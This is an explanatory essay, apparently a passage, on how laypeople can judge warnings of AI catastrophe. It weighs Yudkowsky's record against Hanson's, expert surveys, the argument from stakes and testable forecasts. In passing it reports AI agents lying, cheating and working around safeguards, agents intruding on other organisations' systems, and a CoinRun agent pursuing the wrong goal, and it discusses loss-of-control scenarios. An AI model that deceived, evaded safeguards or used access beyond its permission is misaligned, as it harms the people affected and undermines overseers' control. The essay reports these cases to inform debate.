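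Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath the post that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground. He thought most people with cleaner records had made no big claims, and that outsiders should defer to Yudkowsky on which ideas to take seriously while allowing for his overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that their readers now mostly agreed that AI risk should be taken seriously, and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. His own estimate was in the low to middle single digits. He later wrote that he should have either dropped his claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

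Both men have a point, because they are discussing different decisions. A dissenter can be right about the main idea despite getting numbers badly wrong, as Wegener did with his figure for Greenland. The failed forecasts are a strong reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but they do little to justify ignoring the problem he describes.

Later evidence bears on that problem. In 2018 MIRI compared training an AI to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who use birth control. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced a small example by rewarding an AI for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of a level in the video game CoinRun. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

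The coin experiment supports the warning that training can produce an AI whose priorities differ from its developers' wishes. It gives less support to Yudkowsky's expectation that those priorities will be strange and unpredictable, since running to the end of the level had always led to the coin during training. The researchers also designed the game levels to make this mistake likely, and an AI missing a coin is weak evidence that one would kill everyone.

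A 2026 essay on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence has evidence both for and against the early warnings. It mentions thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to complete their tasks. Anyone who warned in 2001 that capable AI would not automatically behave well can fairly claim some credit. But the essay points out that much of the speculative writing of ten or fifteen years ago imagined superintelligence arriving suddenly and without warning, and that the world has turned out very differently. People have had years to watch weaker systems misbehave and to study them, a period that earlier warnings largely left out.

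Karnofsky's 2012 argument about tools also has a mixed record. He was right that useful AI could begin as a program that gives answers for people to consider. He expected this to remain the normal way to use it, but companies have since connected such programs to the internet and let them act without a person approving each step.

### Robin Hanson, a sceptic

The same tests apply to people who think the danger is exaggerated. Yudkowsky's main opponent in the 2008 debate was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked on AI at NASA and Lockheed. Hanson doubted that one small project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. He thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and what Hanson called content, the accumulated knowledge a system draws on.

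Yudkowsky argued from biology that a few improvements in design could make an enormous difference. He reasoned that the information in a person's genes fits in less than a gigabyte, and that humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees with brains of much the same design. Garfinkel answers that a system with a short description can still need a huge amount of computing power to build. When Hanson asked about the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said that this sounded right only for the final stage, after the AI had acquired nanotechnology.

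Garfinkel judged that Hanson's side fit the following decade better, at least on computing power and data. But Hanson also made a bad call when he praised Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense by having people enter facts by hand. Garfinkel called that project a clear dead end. He also thought Yudkowsky's views were more reasonable than Hanson's on some other points.

| Check | Bostrom, 2014 | Hanson, 2008 |
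|---|---|---|
| Standing | Unclear: an Oxford professor, but in philosophy | Unclear: a professor of economics with some past work in AI |
| Honesty | Pass | Pass |
| Responsibility | Pass: a full argument from a university press, open to specialists' criticism | Pass: a long public debate with his main opponent |
| Consensus | Unclear: few specialists had taken a position | Unclear: most specialists ignored the question |

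Hanson would have beaten Yudkowsky on standing in 2008. Neither did clearly better on conduct, because both answered each other at length. Hanson had the advantage on consensus because most people doubted Yudkowsky's scenario, though few had examined it. A layperson who read the whole debate, which fills 741 pages as a book, would have had fair grounds for siding with Hanson, but might then have wrongly expected the next advance in AI to come from Cyc.

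## What past false negatives imply for dismissing AI risk outsiders

In the argument over AI catastrophe, admirers of Yudkowsky cite scientists whom experts wrongly ignored, and his critics cite people who wrongly predicted the end of the world. The critics start with the stronger argument because their list is much longer.

### The case for dismissal

The best-known argument for ignoring AI risk outsiders is *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, published on Idle Words. In it, strangers in robes come to the door and announce that a UFO is about to visit Earth. After an hour, their arguments have completely convinced the householder. On the inside view, which considers only the arguments, the householder should join them. But the visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and on the outside view these are reasons to shut the door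 however good the arguments seemed.

Cegłowski thought AI risk looked bad from the outside too. Believers expected someone to build a machine with the powers of God, which would either make people immortal or destroy them. They felt they had to act at once, and they needed money. Enthusiasts gave one another more credit for more outlandish ideas, and they argued that no other problem deserved attention because so many future lives were at stake.

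This is a lay test like Anderson's, applied to a movement instead of a scientist. People who had discovered a deadly danger would also feel urgency and ask for money, so those signs hardly help to tell true alarms from false ones. Rewarding outlandish ideas is a more worrying sign, because it would push a group towards extreme beliefs whether or not they were true.

Everyone who has given a date for the end of the world has been wrong so far, but that record is biased because nobody would have survived to report a correct prediction. Warnings of smaller disasters are a fairer sample, and some of the most famous were wrong. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He was wrong by a wide margin, and he had the academic standing that Yudkowsky lacks.

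*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017) answered the talk point by point on MIRI's behalf, which counts in the institute's favour on responsibility. Some of Cegłowski's arguments about the technology also look weaker now. He saw no way for AI systems to improve themselves except by retraining on more data, but AI systems now help to design their successors. He also argued that programmers cannot even make a secure webcam, so they could not hope to give a superintelligence safe values on their only attempt. If he was right, that is a reason to worry about building one.

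The philosopher David Thorstad has made more academic criticisms of the movement. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* he argues that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively, because good ideas get harder to find as a field matures and a process can go only as fast as its slowest step. On his blog, Reflective Altruism, he objects that effective altruists rely on blog and forum posts that have had no outside review, and that they defer too much to a few leaders. The complaint about review is Anderson's responsibility test applied to a community, and it is fair for much of the early writing on AI risk. The strength of the argument about self-improvement doesn't depend on how people in the movement behave.

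A more recent version of the social argument concerns where the idea came from. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, trace current debates to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially the novelist Vernor Vinge's "Singularity", and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes them. But the British statistician I. J. Good had already written in 1965 about a machine intelligent enough to design better machines, and he required that it remain sufficiently controllable, as the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* An idea's origin in fiction gives no reason to think it false, but it is a reason to give less weight to how many people believe it, since a good story spreads whether or not it is true.

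### What the vindicated dissenters prove

The cases of Semmelweis, Wegener and Lykoudis show that a person without the right credentials or conduct can still be right. These cases don't show that Yudkowsky is probably right, or even that his chances are better than they looked, because nobody has counted the people with his profile who were wrong.

AI researchers have a precedent of their own. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early one in the late 1950s, but in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot do some simple tasks, such as telling whether a number of dots is odd or even. Most of the field turned to programs that followed hand-written rules. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues revived interest in neural networks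 in 1986 with a practical way to train networks with several layers, but interest faded again in the 1990s, when other methods worked about as well and were easier to analyse.

Opinion of neural networks turned in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students entered one in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. It missed the right label on 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the best rival. Within a few years almost the whole field had switched to them, and today's chatbots are neural networks.

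Hinton's case is good evidence that most AI researchers can misjudge their own subject for decades, but it gives outsiders little support because he was an insider. By 2005 he had a doctorate in AI, a chair at Toronto and a fellowship of the Royal Society, and he published in the usual places. Like Marshall in 1984, he clearly failed only the consensus check. Outsiders did not foresee the success of neural networks either, as Yudkowsky's failed 2008 forecast about computing power shows. This history is a reason to be less confident in anyone's forecasts about AI, including reassuring ones from experts.

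### Insiders who share the concern

Hinton has since become one of the most prominent people warning of AI catastrophe. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In 2023 he said he saw a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal by people who want to halt the race to build superintelligence, cites both figures.

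In September 2026, a wave of such warnings came from inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030 (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). A senior Anthropic researcher then put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Among the higher estimates Klainerman collects, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

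A layperson who distrusts Yudkowsky for lacking a degree can now ignore him and still hear from qualified people that the danger is serious. Outsiders' testimony now adds little to that broad claim, though it still matters for stronger ones. None of the figures above is close to the near-certainty that Yudkowsky expresses, so a layperson who relies on insiders has a reason to reject that part of his view.

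Agreement among insiders adds much less if they all got the idea from the same place. Paul Christiano, an Anthropic researcher, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, and leading AI pioneers backed him. But *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer, and he and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016. The September warnings also came within days of one another, like the announcements in the marble game, where later players add little information. Coxon's account partly addresses this concern, since he said he had heard the same fears in private from executives who softened them for the press.

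Hinton is a better witness on this point. He knew Bostrom's argument by 2015, but he told *The New Yorker* that year that he did not expect such AI before 2070, and he did not campaign about it. He changed his mind in 2023, partly for a reason of his own, which was that copies of a digital network can instantly pool what each has learned and brains cannot. He did not think of the danger independently, but Goldman's condition rules out only people who would have agreed whatever the truth. Hinton is evidently not one of them, because he heard the argument and stayed fairly calm for eight years. LeCun heard the same arguments and has dismissed fears of extinction throughout.

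Hinton's judgement has limits too. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still hiring them in 2025.

People who work for AI companies also have an interest in making their products sound powerful. Coxon denied that the fears were a marketing stunt, and gave up his job to say so. In the same month Amodei called on the industry to slow down, after AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems. President Trump rejected the idea (Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A slowdown would cost Anthropic money, though a leading company might gain from rules that held its rivals back.

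### What surveys of AI researchers show

The views of a few famous people don't show what a field believes, and the early attempts to find out were small. The survey that people cited ten years ago, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, covered 550 people in four groups. One group had attended a philosophy conference that Müller organised, and another belonged to the Greek association for AI researchers. Bostrom was also promoting a theory that the survey asked about.

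The standard source is now an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which wrote to everyone it could find who had published in six leading AI outlets. It had 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and the researchers paid participants. One version of the main question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people.

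Because 85% of the researchers contacted did not reply, a critic could say that only worried people did. Of those who replied, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at everything. Even if every nonrespondent would have put the chance below 10%, about 1,000 published researchers, or one in 18 of those contacted, put it at 10% or higher. That is too many to say that experts see no danger, but nowhere near a consensus.

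The truth is probably closer to the survey's results than to this worst case. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Women and people who had studied in Asia were both less likely to reply. Women gave less extreme answers, while those who had studied in Asia gave higher risk estimates, so these two biases work in opposite directions.

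The best way to check whether activists skewed the survey is to exclude them. Among respondents who had thought little or hardly at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer was still 5%. This is evidence against bias, but it also makes the answer less informative. Someone who cannot remember thinking about a question has no expert knowledge of it to report, and 5% may be what people say when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

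This doubt is stronger because estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes a 2023 study in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given some familiar risks as examples, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

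| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, given AI that outperforms people at everything | 38% gave at least 10% |
| Audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard | Almost the same question as the first row | Mean 50.5% |
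| 241 AI language models, 2026 | Same question as the first row | 10% |
| Respondents in a 2023 study | Extinction by 2100 from any cause, as a percentage | Median 5% |
| Respondents in the same study | The same, as "1 in X" | Median about 1 in 15 million |

The language models come from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the question to systems from 33 developers. Their agreement is almost no evidence about the danger, since the models learned from largely the same human writing. This shared training is an extreme case of the dependence Goldman warned about.

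Researchers' forecasts on other questions also change with the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that the median forecast in 2023 for AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the median differed by more than 69 years.

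More recent surveys are harder to use. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. A larger 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is striking if the sample was representative, but a researcher could want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks without fearing extinction.

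*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts knew little about the main ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least worried least. The arguments may persuade anyone who studies them, as people who favour the warnings will say, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. A survey at one moment cannot separate the two explanations, but an experiment that gave the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers could.

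### Whether there is a consensus to dissent from

A dissenter from an expert majority has low odds of being right, but those odds do not apply to an AI risk outsider if experts have not reached a view. Scott Alexander made this argument on Slate Star Codex in 2017. He had once thought he was defying a consensus on AI, but at a conference at Asilomar in California he heard researchers from Harvard and MIT voice the same concerns. He wrote that nobody would claim a consensus in favour of Bostrom's theories, but that it was also indefensible to claim one against them.

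Two groups published very different positions on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers entirely, unless companies deliberately slow down. They say that companies are "not on track" to align such a system, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

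In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society. But they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change, which will be slowly. They see alignment as only one of many defences, and resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm, as the most neglected. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained why they had trouble finding a middle ground between their view and the AI Futures Project's.

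Anderson told laypeople to look for reports by leading scientific bodies. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts wrote for some thirty governments, with Bengio as chair. Its first edition, in January 2025, said that experts disagreed widely about whether people might lose control of AI. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. The claim of "broad consensus" in *An International Agreement* is defensible only in its weaker form, that the threat deserves to be addressed.

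So Alexander's description still holds, and under Anderson's rule a layperson should suspend judgement on how likely a catastrophe is, neither dismissing the danger nor accepting it. A layperson can still reject Yudkowsky's near-certainty, which few AI researchers share.

Suspending judgement is harder to accept when events move fast. The essay on Planned Obsolescence notes that the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the Earth, 94 years before the international climate panel's first report. If the AI Futures Project is right, there won't be 94 years to reach a consensus on AI. The essay still defends the slow habits of science, arguing that relaxing them would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to sensible AI rules, and expresses hope that a consensus can form faster this time.

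### The argument from stakes

Many people who worry about AI respond that even a small chance of everyone dying justifies a great deal of effort to prevent it. The obvious objection is that anyone could demand the same effort by predicting a large enough disaster. Cegłowski complained that people can talk themselves into almost anything by multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities.

The objection is right about tiny probabilities. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, enough to justify very expensive precautions. A 1 in 15 million chance means about 530, roughly as many as die on the world's roads in four hours. People gave both probabilities in answer to the same question, asked in two formats, so the argument from stakes depends heavily on a number no one has measured well.

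Some advocates reply that future generations make even a tiny probability decisive. Thorstad showed in *High Risk, Low Reward* that this does not follow. Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, r, and that each century humanity survives has the same value, v. If people get through this century, the whole future, counting this century, is worth v / r on average, because humanity then lasts 1 / r centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through it by r. The gain is therefore

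r × (v / r) = v

That is one century's worth of human life, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Trillions of future lives enter the calculation only if the risk will be much lower after this century. Many people who fear AI believe it will be, because they think a safe superintelligence would protect humanity from later dangers, but that claim needs its own evidence. Even without it, one century of everyone's lives is worth considerable sacrifice to protect.

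Past mistakes in dismissing outsiders don't mean we should act on every warning. Cegłowski opens his talk with the physicists at Los Alamos, who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set off a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the atmosphere. The idea sounded absurd, but they analyzed it and found a satisfactory margin of safety. A strange warning deserves that kind of analysis if it includes something definite to check, because checking takes little effort. The UFO believers in robes offer nothing to check. A worldwide pause in AI development is a far bigger sacrifice than a calculation and could delay useful medicines, so the danger must be much more probable to justify a pause than to justify research into it.

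### Testing the claim before a disaster

The Los Alamos physicists could trust their calculation because they understood nuclear reactions well. Nobody has a comparable theory of minds more capable than our own, so people who disagree about AI have to rely on other evidence. Doctors and geologists had an easier task, because they could test hand-washing, ulcer drugs and seafloor spreading without putting everyone at risk.

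Some claims about AI can be tested in similar ways. Daniel Kokotajlo, who trained in philosophy and worked on governance at OpenAI, led the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, which made dated predictions about progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on numerical measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the figure to about 75%. In November their error was in the opposite direction. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. The forecasters estimated that AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Publishing errors in both directions is the kind of conduct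 that Garfinkel found missing in Yudkowsky. But the November forecast relies mainly on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

Accurate short-term forecasts are only modest evidence that someone is right about catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. Their median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research ability were mostly accurate. That makes them worth hearing on how fast AI is advancing, but people who expect a good outcome could have made the same forecasts.

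The most important claim is that a system able to overpower its makers will behave differently from the weaker ones people have tested. Experiments like the one with the coin can show that training goes wrong in small systems, but not whether a method that fixes those systems will work on one that nobody could switch off. Yudkowsky thinks that people get only one attempt at this. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions will hold back AI's effects, there will be many chances to notice trouble and correct it. How far anyone can test the danger in advance therefore depends on how fast AI takes over its own development, which the two sides dispute.

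Both sides have at least agreed to measure that. Kapoor and colleagues set AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, reviewers should begin accepting such papers by the end of 2027. A layperson who cannot understand the papers will still be able to see whether reviewers accept them.
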